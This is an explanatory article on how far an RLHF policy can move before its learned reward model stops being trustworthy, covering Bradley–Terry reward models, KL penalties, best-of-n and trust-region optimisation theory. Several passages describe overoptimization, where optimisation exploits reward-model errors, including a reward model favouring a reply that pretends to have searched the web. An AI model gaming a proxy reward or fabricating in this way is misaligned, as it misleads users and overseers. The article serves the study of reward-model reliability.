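# How far a policy can move before its learned reward stops being trustworthy

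## What is a learned reward, and how is a policy's movement measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is still a standard part of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the method in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a preference model to them, then optimise the language model against the preference model. RLHF suits goals that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as being helpful or summarising well.

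The last step needs a score for every response the language model tries. People could not supply nearly that many, so a neural network does. That network learned from a limited set of responses, and optimisation then changes which responses the language model gives. How far can they change before the scores stop being trustworthy? Answering this requires knowing where the scores come from and how to measure the change.

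### From comparisons to scores

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the public PRISM dataset, in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred the second answer. A preference dataset contains many such records, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

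Getting from comparisons to scores takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is a network that produces these scores. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the final internal state into a single number. They then adjust the network to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over the dataset:

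loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

All logarithms here are natural. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses get equal scores, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower, so confident mistakes affect the network's training most.

The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score has no effect, and a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. The labels are also noisy. In the work by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model therefore shouldn't be expected to judge every pair correctly, even on familiar material.

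### Why the scores may not travel

In the standard recipe, the compared responses come from the supervised fine-tuned model, which is the language model after it has learned to imitate good examples and before any reinforcement learning. The *policy* is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the dataset.

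More comparisons between responses like those already in the dataset would not fix this, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains. If the network cannot reproduce human judgement exactly, fitting finds the best compromise for the responses in the dataset, and the best compromise for a later policy's responses is generally different. The original fit therefore does worse on the new responses than a fit to those responses would, even with unlimited data from the original distribution. A network that could match human judgement everywhere would avoid this problem, at least with unlimited data, but no one has such a network.

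Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives an example in which researchers wrote two replies to a question about US presidential elections. The first admitted ignorance, while the second pretended to have run a Google search and gave subtly inaccurate facts. The company's reward models scored the second much higher, which may be because they had been trained only on machine-written samples and the fabrication was written by a human.

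Reward models are more likely to misjudge responses unlike their training data, but they do not always do so. The same reward models gave clearly lower scores to harmful replies in a dialogue dataset quite unlike their training data, and policies more than fifty times smaller than the model behind most of the comparisons still improved against them. Reinforcement learning turns scattered errors into a systematic problem because it searches for high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, and the *true reward* is what people want from a response. *Overoptimization* is the regime in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

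### The objective and its exact solution

Most RLHF recipes therefore charge the policy for moving. They maximise

expected proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen *reference policy*, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and β is the KL coefficient, the price of movement. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it holds the outputs near those the reward model has seen.

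KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

with the sum running over all possible responses y. Natural logarithms make the unit the *nat*. In words, KL is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of how many times likelier each has become. Zero means no change, and 2.3 nats means that responses have become ten times likelier on (geometric) average. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice, as Lambert, in *Regularization*, sets out, the training code samples responses from the policy, adds up the log-probabilities that each of the two models gives to the tokens, and averages the differences.

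The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a training method of their own:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The policy π* multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a one-line proof that π* maximizes the objective. For any policy q, the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(q ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero when q is π* and negative otherwise. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula for π* as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

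Here is the arithmetic on the South African question, with three possible answers and made-up rewards.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated name | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Correct name | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| Correct name, heavily padded | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.946 |
| *Mean proxy reward* | 0.50 | | 1.06 | 1.94 |
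| *KL from reference, nats* | 0 | | 0.30 | 2.02 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their total, 2.15, gives the fourth column. At β = 0.25 the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the padded answer gets nearly all the probability. The reference policy gave that answer least often, so the reward model had the least data on it. Suppose people would score it 0.4 and agree with the other two scores. Then the mean true reward rises from 0.34 under the reference policy to 0.52 at β = 1 and falls to 0.43 at β = 0.25, while the mean proxy reward rises at both steps.

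The solution depends on the reward only through r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. How far the policy moves at a fixed β therefore depends on how widely the reward model spreads its scores. One could instead set a *KL budget* K, an upper limit on the divergence, and maximise the proxy reward within it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the two problems have the same answer for a matching β, and that either version limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. That seems right, because the KL term contains no information about what people want.

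A real training run may stop well short of the ideal distribution the formula describes, or end up at a different one. Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution, lowering β tends to push the network towards a few high-scoring outputs.

### Why take the square root

People often speak of "KL distance", but KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense. It changes when the two distributions swap places, for one thing. It also grows in the wrong way for small movements. Take a policy that gives two answers with equal probability and shift it to 55/45: the KL is 0.005 nats. Shift it to 60/40, twice as far, and the KL is 0.020 nats, four times as much. KL sits at its minimum of zero when the distributions match, so the first-order change vanishes and the squared term leads. The square root undoes the squaring. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws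 for Reward Model Overoptimization*, accordingly define

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

and in the example d goes from 0.07 to 0.14, doubling as it should.

That reasoning covers only small movements. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses differ by at most d/√2. This bound reaches 1 at a KL of 2 nats, where it becomes uninformative because probabilities can never differ by more than 1, and RLHF runs routinely go further than that. The case for using d at these larger divergences is mostly empirical. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* found that the proxy reward rose roughly linearly with √KL during training, at divergences that typically stayed below 100 nats. This may be less odd than it sounds, since KL adds up over the tokens of a response, and a large total can consist of modest shifts at each token.

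A policy can also move without any training. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which amounts to a new policy whose KL one can work out on paper. Place each response on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the share of reference samples it outscores. A single sample lands anywhere on the scale with equal probability, while the best of n lands at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

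KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 8,192 this comes to about 8.0 nats, or d ≈ 2.8. Doubling n adds only another 0.7 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the KL. Researchers had used it for years as an exact equality. With two equally likely answers, the real KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the n samples rarely repeat, which is generally true of paragraphs of text but not of yes-or-no answers.

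Gao and colleagues warn against reading too much into any of these numbers. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. So d works best for comparing runs of the same method.

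### Two distances, one name

Reinforcement learning changes a policy through many small updates, so its movement can be measured in two ways. The *per-update distance* is how far the policy moves from its previous version. The *cumulative distance* is how far it has moved from the reference policy over the whole run, which is the same quantity as d.

A tight limit on each update does little to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point in total. Suppose each update moves the policy a distance d of 0.01, where d is the square root of the KL, so the KL per update is 0.0001 nats. If a thousand updates all point the same way, and the small-step approximation holds throughout, the policy ends up at a distance of 10, or 100 nats. If they point in random directions, it ends up at about 0.3, or 0.1 nats. Real runs look more like the first case. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues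 saw KL grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew about in proportion to the steps.

The literature uses "trust region" for limits on both distances, the one from the previous policy and the one from the reference policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) constrains the divergence between the old policy and the new one, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the trust region as the set of policies within a given KL of the current one, so the region moves with the policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term the same way and explains that the limit is needed because each update optimises a *surrogate*, an easier-to-compute stand-in for the real objective that is a good approximation only near the policy that produced the samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead uses "trust-region penalty"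 for the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the region stays fixed for the whole run. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) mixes the two senses in one passage, where it introduces a trust region around a "fixed reference policy" and then names the previous policy as a typical choice for that reference.

Confusing the two limits matters because a policy can stay within the per-step limit throughout a run and still end up far outside the limit on cumulative distance. Cumulative distance seems more relevant to the reward model, whose training data came from near the start of the run, but it only loosely tracks distance from that data. Stiennon and colleagues gathered comparisons from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written summaries and various baselines, so their reward model's training data need not have centred on the reference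 policy. It is therefore unclear which distance determines whether the reward can still be trusted. Where a rule checks the final answer and no learned reward is involved, some developers drop the KL penalty entirely, as *DAPO* (2025) does for training on long chains of reasoning. Where the reward is learned, nothing in the standard objective compares it with fresh human judgements as the policy moves.

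## How do trust-region methods decide how far to trust a model?

In numerical optimisation, trust-region methods routinely compare the improvement a model predicted with the improvement that resulted, a check that standard RLHF leaves out. For example, computing the drag of a single wing shape may take hours of simulation, so an engineer fits a faster approximate model, called a surrogate, near the current shape and runs an optimiser on it. The engineer then runs one full simulation of the resulting shape. If the improvement is about as large as the surrogate predicted, the next search may go further from its starting point. If it falls well short, the next search has to stay closer. The *trust region* is the neighbourhood in which the search may rely on the surrogate, and the *radius* is its size. The idea goes back to Kenneth Levenberg's work in the 1940s and Donald Marquardt's in the 1960s,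 and "Trust Region Policy Optimization" later adopted the name.

### The basic algorithm

Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, set out the method as a loop. For an objective f that one wants to maximise, each pass goes as follows. (Textbooks usually minimise, which only changes the signs.)

1. Build a model m of the objective around the current point x.
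2. Find a step s, no longer than the radius Δ, that raises the model by enough.
3. Evaluate the true objective at x + s.
4. Compute the *acceptance ratio*, ρ = [f(x + s) − f(x)] / [m(x + s) − m(x)].
5. Move to x + s if ρ reaches a threshold. Otherwise stay at x.
6. Change the radius according to ρ, and begin again.

The acceptance ratio is the actual improvement divided by the improvement the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact, 0 means the step produced no improvement, and a negative ratio means the step made the objective worse.

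A common rule halves the radius when ρ is below 0.25, doubles it when ρ is above 0.75, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. These numbers are conventions, and practice varies a lot. Gould and colleagues, whose sensitivity analysis Rieussec and Bastin cite, recommend thresholds of 0.0001 and 0.99. Their rule shrinks the radius to a quarter of the step length after a failure and expands it to as much as 3.5 times the step length after a success. With these thresholds, almost any improvement is enough to keep the radius from shrinking, but the radius grows only when the improvement nearly matches or exceeds the model's prediction.

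The step length matters because a step can stop well inside the region, and ρ then tests the model only that far out. Suppose the radius is 8 and a step of length 1 fails. Halving the radius to 4 leaves the failed point inside the region, so the optimiser may propose it again, which would require another resource-intensive evaluation. Similarly, some rules expand the radius only if the step reached the boundary, because otherwise the radius did not limit the step.

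### A worked example

For example, an algorithm might start at x = 0 to maximize f(x) = 2x − x², which has its maximum at x = 1. Its model is the tangent line at x = 0, which has slope 2. With a radius of 2, the line predicts a gain of 4, but f(2) = f(0) = 0, so the algorithm rejects the step and halves the radius. With a radius of 1, the line predicts a gain of 2 and f rises by 1. The ratio of actual to predicted gain is ρ = 0.5, and the algorithm accepts the step.

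If the algorithm builds a new model at x = 1, the new model is the flat tangent there, which predicts no gain in any direction, so the search stops at the maximum. The table shows what happens if the algorithm keeps the old line instead.

| Current point | Model | Radius | Predicted gain | Actual gain | ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slope 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | reject, halve radius |
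| 0 | slope 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | accept, keep radius |
| 1 | slope 2, out of date | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | reject, halve radius |
| 1 | slope 2, out of date | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | reject, halve radius |
| 1 | slope 2, out of date | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.13 | reject, halve radius |

No radius makes the outdated line usable. At x = 1, a step of length s gives ρ = −s/2, which is negative however short the step. Measuring ρ still helps, because the algorithm rejects every harmful step and stays at x = 1. An optimiser that never evaluated the true objective would keep moving up the line. At x = 3 the line's value is 6 while the true objective is −3, which is overoptimization in one dimension.

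### What convergence requires

Convergence here means that the slope of the true objective goes to zero along the sequence of points. The result is a stationary point, which is usually a local optimum but is not guaranteed to be the best point overall.

The classical theory assumes *exactness at the centre*, meaning that the model matches the objective's value and gradient at the current point. It also assumes that the gradient changes at a bounded rate and that the objective is bounded (above, when maximising). Under these conditions, the model's error over a step of length s is at most proportional to s², while the predicted gain is roughly proportional to s. Shrinking the radius therefore reduces the error faster than the gain. In the example, the tangent's error is exactly s². At a radius of 1, the error is 1 and the predicted gain is 2, so the error is 50% of the gain. At a radius of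 0.1, the error is 0.01 and the predicted gain is 0.2, so the error is 5% of the gain.

This gives a size below which a step must pass the test. Rieussec and Bastin state it as

Δ ≤ κ(1 − η)‖g‖ / (L + ‖H‖)

where η is the threshold for ρ, g is the gradient, L bounds how fast the true gradient changes, H holds the model's curvature, and κ is a constant below 1 that depends on how well the optimiser searches the model. At x = 0 in the example, g = 2, L = 2 and H = 0. With a threshold of 0.25 and κ close to 1, any radius up to about 0.75 is safe. The actual limit is 1.5, so the guarantee is cautious by a factor of two. The formula also shows why a safe radius at one point may not be safe at another, since it shrinks as the gradient does.

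Many surrogates are not tangent lines and have no access to the true gradient. For them, the theory replaces exactness with a pair of error bounds. A model is *fully linear* on a region of radius Δ if, everywhere in that region,

|f − m| ≤ κ₁Δ² and ‖∇f − ∇m‖ ≤ κ₂Δ

with constants κ₁ and κ₂ that stay the same as the radius changes. These are the bounds that a tangent line satisfies automatically (in the example κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 2), now imposed on any kind of model. They have a cost. When the gradient at the centre is exact, the radius can stay large near the optimum and the method can take long, fast steps there. When accuracy depends on the radius, as Rieussec and Bastin point out, the radius has to go to zero to guarantee an accurate model near the optimum.

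The step must also achieve *sufficient decrease* (the term comes from minimisation), because even a perfect model is useless if the optimiser barely moves on it. The step must achieve a fixed fraction of the improvement available at the Cauchy point, which is the best point along the model's steepest direction within the region. This condition is easy to satisfy, and the optimiser can meet it without solving the inner problem exactly.

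Finally, the threshold for accepting a step should be above zero. An algorithm that accepts any improvement, however small compared with the predicted amount, can fail to converge. Rieussec and Bastin cite a one-dimensional example by Yuan in which such an algorithm cycles among three points, two of which are not stationary.

### How wrong may the gradient be?

Requiring the gradient error to shrink in step with the radius is sometimes more than one needs. Richard Carter's work from 1991 on inexact gradients uses a relative condition instead: the error must be at most a fixed fraction ζ of the model gradient's own length,

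‖∇f − g‖ ≤ ζ‖g‖

How large ζ can be depends on the threshold ρ has to exceed. For a very short step in the direction of g, the model predicts a gain of ‖g‖ times the step length. The gradient error can cancel at most a fraction ζ of that gain, so the true gain is at least (1 − ζ) times the predicted one. As the radius shrinks, ρ therefore ends up no lower than about 1 − ζ. A gradient error of up to 75% is tolerable if ρ has to exceed 0.25, but only up to 25% if ρ has to exceed 0.75.

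The outdated line from the example always has slope 2, while the true slope at x is 2 − 2x, so its relative error is exactly x. For a step of length s, its acceptance ratio ρ is 1 − x − s/2. At x = 0.5, short steps still give a ratio close to 0.5, so the algorithm can keep using the old line. Beyond x = 0.75, no step reaches 0.25. An old model can therefore remain useful for a while after the point where it was exact, and the ratio shows when it no longer is. A low ρ can result from a step that is too long or a gradient that is wrong, and shrinking the radius fixes only the step length.

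### Which rules for the radius work?

Researchers have proposed many rules for changing the radius and have usually proved convergence for each one separately. Rieussec and Bastin show that three conditions are enough for any rule:

- **Lower bound.** The radius never falls below a fixed multiple of the smallest gradient seen so far, divided by a bound on the curvature.
- **Contraction.** After a poor ratio, the radius shrinks by at least a fixed factor.
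- **Expansion.** After a good ratio, the radius grows by at most a fixed factor.

The lower bound keeps the search from stalling while the gradient is nonzero. Together with contraction, it ensures that the gradient goes to zero, provided that the model's curvature stays bounded. With the cap on expansion as well, the algorithm needs at most a constant times 1/ε² iterations to reach a point where the gradient is no larger than ε, so reaching a gradient ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many iterations. No method that uses only values and gradients can improve on that rate in the worst case.

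While the gradient exceeds ε, the lower bound keeps the radius above a fixed multiple of ε, so every successful step improves the objective by at least a fixed multiple of ε². The total possible improvement is finite, which limits the number of successful steps. Failed steps shrink the radius, but it cannot fall below its lower bound, so most contractions must reverse earlier expansions. If each failure halves the radius and each success at most doubles it, there can be at most about one failure per success, plus a number that grows only with log(1/ε). Without a cap on how much one success can expand the radius, the number of failures needed to shrink it again would have no limit.

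Rieussec and Bastin say that the convergence and complexity theorems are not new. Their contribution is the range of rules the theorems cover, and they check five families. These include rules with fixed factors, rules that tie the radius to the length of the last step, rules that tie it to the size of the gradient, and *retrospective* rules, which recompute the ratio for the last step with the new model in the denominator. Retrospective rules make sense because the next step relies on the new model, so its accuracy matters more than the old model's.

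A rule that keeps the radius constant regardless of the ratio fails the contraction condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a constant radius may still work on a particular problem, but these theorems give no reason to expect it.

### Surrogates in engineering

Engineers also cared about this theory because they already had fast approximations of their slow simulations and wanted to use them without ending up at the optimum of the approximation. *A globally convergent method to accelerate large-scale optimization using on-the-fly model hyperreduction* (Wen and Zahr, 2022) credits Natalia Alexandrov's work with a practical and rigorous framework for this, which she published with Dennis, Lewis and Torczon in 1998 as "model management". The surrogate may be a coarser simulation, a half-finished computation or a curve fitted to past results, but it must agree with the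 full simulation in value and gradient at the centre of each region.

A surrogate that does not agree can be corrected by adding a constant and a slope. If c is the cheap model, then

m(x + s) = c(x + s) + [f(x) − c(x)] + [∇f(x) − ∇c(x)] · s

matches f at x to first order, however poor c was. The correction needs the true value and gradient at x, so it takes a fresh evaluation at every new centre. What the cheap model contributes is its guess at the curvature further out, and a better guess allows a larger radius.

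Wen and Zahr distinguish between building a surrogate once, in advance, and rebuilding it as the search proceeds. A surrogate built in advance must be accurate everywhere the optimiser might go. The number of samples needed grows very quickly with the number of parameters, and many samples fall in regions the optimiser never visits. In general, the result is also not guaranteed to be near the true optimum. Their own method builds a new surrogate at each trust-region centre, just accurate enough to satisfy the convergence conditions there. On two fluid-flow problems with up to 18 shape parameters, they report speedups of more than 18 times over optimising the full simulation directly, including the computation needed to build the surrogates. The reward model in the standard RLHF recipe is a surrogate built in advance.

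When gradients are unavailable, the surrogate must be built from function values alone, so the placement of the sample points matters. Three points on a line, however close together, can't determine the slope across it. Lefebvre, De Belie and Crevecoeur (2018), in *A Radial Basis Function Based Optimization Algorithm with Regular Simplex Set Geometry*, therefore discard and replace points as the region moves and shrinks, so that the set stays spread out enough for the model to be fully linear.

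They also describe a check for the algorithm to make before it stops. A flat model may mean that the search has reached an optimum, or only that the model is inaccurate. Suppose the aim is a true gradient no larger than ε. When the model's gradient falls to ε/2, the algorithm checks whether the model is fully linear on a region of radius ε/(2κ₂). If it is, the gradient error is at most ε/2, so the true gradient is at most ε and the algorithm can stop. If it is not, the algorithm shrinks the region to that radius, builds a new model and continues.

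Fitting a full quadratic model in 20 variables takes 231 evaluations, one for each coefficient. *BUP-TR* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses about 41 points at that size and fills in the rest from a prior built from information the run has already produced, such as earlier models. The resulting models are fully linear only if the prior is accurate on the scale of the current region, so old information must be more accurate as the radius shrinks. If the prior meets this condition and the sample points meet some conditions of their own, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations, including those used to repair the sample set.

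### A region that is not a ball

The trust regions described so far limit the distance from the current point as a stand-in for the surrogate's error. *A Trust-Region Framework for Optimization Using Hermite Kernel Surrogate Models* (Ullmann, Ehring et al., 2025) limits the error directly. Its surrogate is a smooth function that matches the true objective's value and gradient at every evaluated point. For surrogates of this type, a formula gives an upper bound on the error at any location. The bound is the product of a factor that depends only on where the evaluated points lie and a single number that measures how complicated the true objective is. The trust region consists of all points where this bound, relative to the surrogate's value, is at most Δ. This region can stretch a long way along directions the search has already explored, and it can include places far from the current point.

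The error bound also lets the algorithm reject some proposed points without simulating them. It takes the surrogate's value at the point, plus or minus the error bound, and compares this range with the surrogate's value after a single basic step. If even the optimistic end of the range is no better than that value, the algorithm rejects the point and shrinks the region. If even the pessimistic end is good enough, it accepts the point, then evaluates the true objective there to compute ρ and build the next surrogate. Otherwise, it has to run the simulation before deciding.

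The method saved few evaluations on small problems. In one dimension it took an average of 5.6 evaluations over five starting points, against 6.2 for two standard solvers, but it took 9.8 with a badly chosen kernel width. On a two-parameter physics problem it took 6.8, against 7.0 for the better of the standard solvers. That comparison excludes the simulations used to estimate the objective's complexity, which is generally unknown. Ullmann and colleagues expected little gain on such simple problems, and they report a clearer advantage on a heating problem with twelve parameters. Their convergence theorem assumes that every iteration passes the sufficient-decrease test, which they acknowledge is restrictive.

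An error bound of this kind is useful because it gives a trust region before any new evaluation. But it is reliable only if the true objective belongs to the family of smooth functions the kernel describes, and if we have estimated its complexity correctly.

### When evaluations are noisy

Everything above supposes that one can evaluate the true objective exactly. If each evaluation is noisy, a bad step can look good, and the algorithm may accept it and enlarge the radius as well. Chen, Menickelly and Scheinberg (2016), in *Stochastic Optimization Using a Trust-Region Method and Random Models*, analysed a method for this situation called STORM. It follows the basic loop, except that the surrogate is random and the ratio uses estimates of f at the two points. They require two things at every iteration, whatever has happened before:

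- With probability at least p, the surrogate is fully linear on the current region.
- With probability at least q, both estimates are within a small fixed multiple of Δ² of the true values.

When either condition fails, the errors may be arbitrarily large. The probabilities p and q can stay constant, whereas earlier analyses required the chance of failure to approach zero during the run.

The method tolerates failures because one alone usually does no damage. If the surrogate is bad but the estimates are good, the ratio shows that the step is bad. If the surrogate is good but the estimates are bad, the worst likely outcome is that the algorithm rejects a good step. To ensure this, STORM also rejects any step for which the radius is large compared with the model's gradient. The algorithm can accept a harmful step only when both fail, which happens with probability at most (1 − p)(1 − q). For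 typical settings, Chen and colleagues find that this product must be no more than 1/440, which holds if p and q are each a little over 95%. The true gradient then goes to zero with probability one, even though the algorithm can't identify which accepted steps were real improvements.

*Convergence Rate Analysis of a Stochastic Trust Region Method via Supermartingales* (Blanchet, Cartis and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the restriction on step size and added a convergence rate. If an iteration's approximations are accurate with probability p, the expected number of iterations is at most on the order of ε⁻²/(2p − 1). The dependence on ε is the same as without noise, but unreliable approximations multiply the bound by 1/(2p − 1), which is 1.1 at p = 0.95, 2 at p = 0.75 and 10 at p = 0.55.

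However, the total number of evaluations depends more on how many each estimate needs than on the number of iterations. The estimates must be accurate to within a multiple of Δ², because the improvements the algorithm must detect can be that small. If the noise averages out to zero, averaging repeated evaluations can reach any accuracy, but the error of the mean falls only with the square root of the number of repeats. The number of repeats must therefore grow like 1/Δ⁴, so each halving of the radius multiplies it by 16. With a noise variance of 1, a permitted error of Δ² and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the standard bound gives 20 repeats at a radius of 1, 320 at a radius of 0.5 and 5,120 at a radius of 0.25.

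That is a worst-case requirement. In tests on 53 problems, Chen and colleagues let the number of samples grow only like 1/Δ and STORM still did very well, though they chose that rate after trying several on the same problems. But checking a short step unavoidably takes more samples than checking a long one, because the improvement is smaller and the noise is the same.

### What if the evaluations are biased?

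Averaging removes noise when evaluations are right on average. Chen and colleagues also consider biased evaluations. Suppose a computation usually returns the correct value but occasionally crashes and returns a meaningless one, known only not to exceed some bound. The mean of many runs then converges to the wrong number, and optimising that mean leads to the wrong solution. STORM still converges, provided that crashes are rare enough at every point. In that setting it recomputes the values at each iteration and does not average them, because averaging would let one bad value distort many good ones.

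Chen and colleagues tested this on minimisation problems in which a failed computation returned −10,000, which could make a bad step look like a large improvement. Their theory required each component of the computation to succeed at least 96% of the time for a simple function of two variables, and at least 99.9% of the time for ten variables. In the experiments, the method still worked at success rates quite a bit lower than these.

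The proof does not cover errors that occur every time. If the computation always fails at certain points, repeating it never yields a correct value there, and Chen and colleagues believe that no local method can provably converge without extra information about where those points are. A constant error cancels when one value is subtracted from another, but an error that changes steadily from place to place does not. Suppose every evaluation of 2x − x² is too high by 0.5x. Over a step of length Δ, the error adds 0.5Δ to the measured gain, while the permitted error shrinks like Δ², so below some radius the accuracy condition fails every time rather than occasionally. If the surrogate is built from the same evaluations, the ratio does not reveal the error. At x = 1, the true maximum, the measured slope is 0.5. A step of 0.25 has a predicted gain of 0.125 and a measured gain of 0.0625, so ρ =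 0.5 and the algorithm accepts the step, although the true objective falls from 1 to 0.94.

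## Which errors do the step limits in RLHF guard against?

The step limits in RLHF guard mainly against errors from reusing old samples. Generating responses takes a lot of computing time, so training code usually has the current policy write a batch, scores it, and takes several gradient steps on it. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limit each update so that the old samples remain a fair guide to the new policy. Training would need these limits even if the reward were perfect, and they do little to protect against errors in the reward model.

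### What the TRPO surrogate leaves out

For a language model, a *state* is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an *action* is the next token. The *advantage* A(s, a) of token a in state s is the expected reward after choosing that token, minus the policy's average expected reward from that state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* starts from an exact identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

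J(new) − J(old) = Σ_s N_new(s) · Σ_a π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

J is the expected total reward and N_new(s) is how often the new policy reaches state s. Nobody knows N_new without running the new policy, so the surrogate L uses the old policy's visits instead:

L(new) = J(old) + Σ_s N_old(s) · Σ_a π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

L can be estimated from the old policy's samples by multiplying each sampled token's advantage by the *probability ratio* w = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s). L approximates J, the new policy's expected reward. It accounts for the new policy's different choices in each state but ignores that those choices lead to different states. When the two policies are equal, L and J have the same value and gradient, as classical trust-region theory requires at the centre of the region.

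How wrong can L be further out? Suppose that in every state the two policies' next-token probabilities differ by at most D in total variation, meaning that no set of tokens gains or loses more than D. After t tokens, the chance that the two policies have written different text is then at most about tD. The old policy's average advantage in any state is zero, so the new policy's average there is at most 2D times the largest advantage, A_max. The surrogate errs only when the texts have diverged *and* the new policy's average advantage differs from zero, so its error is proportional to D². Adding this up over all steps, with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight, and using the fact that D² is at most the KL, gives

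J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · KL_max, with C = 4 · A_max · γ / (1 − γ)²

where KL_max is the largest KL between the old and new next-token distributions in any state. The right-hand side equals J(old) if the policy stays put. Any update that raises it therefore raises J too, and repeating such updates never lowers the expected reward.

In practice the penalty is far too strict. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, so a step of 0.001 nats would need a predicted gain of almost 40 to guarantee any improvement. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and caps the average KL per update at δ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* later proved that an update under such a cap can lose at most √(2δ) · γ / (1 − γ)² times the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average advantage. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 1,400. A smaller cap reduces the possible loss, but the bound is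 too loose to help choose the cap.

Language models usually get one reward at the end of a response, with no discount (γ = 1), which makes C infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* bounds the error in this case at 2 · R_max · T(T − 1) · D², for responses of up to T tokens and rewards no larger than R_max in size. For 1,000 tokens, rewards between −1 and 1, and D = 0.001, the bound is 2.0, which is the whole range of the reward. A second bound, 4 · R_max times the average total variation summed over the response, is tighter when the policy barely changes at most tokens. With the same rewards, if that sum is 0.01, the error is at most 0.04.

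### Three parts of a change in true reward

Suppose a toy policy writes two tokens, each A or B with equal probability, and a reward model scores AA as 1 and everything else as 0. An update raises the probability of A to 0.6 at both positions. The mean proxy reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.10 because it adds the separate effects of the two changes and leaves out their interaction.

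Now suppose that people would score AA 0.2 and everything else 0.6. The change in true reward has three parts:

change in true reward = predicted proxy gain + sampling-shift error + change in reward-model error

The last part is the mean of (true reward − proxy reward) under the new policy, minus the same mean under the old one.

| Chance of A after the update | Predicted gain | Sampling-shift error | Change in reward-model error | Change in true reward |
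|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.010 | −0.154 | −0.044 |
| 0.51 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | −0.0141 | −0.0040 |

Making the step one-tenth as long cuts the sampling-shift error from 10% of the predicted gain to 1%. The reward-model error falls only from 154% to 141%, and it would level off at 140% for even shorter steps. Because this error is larger than the predicted gain, a shorter step still lowers the true reward, though by less.

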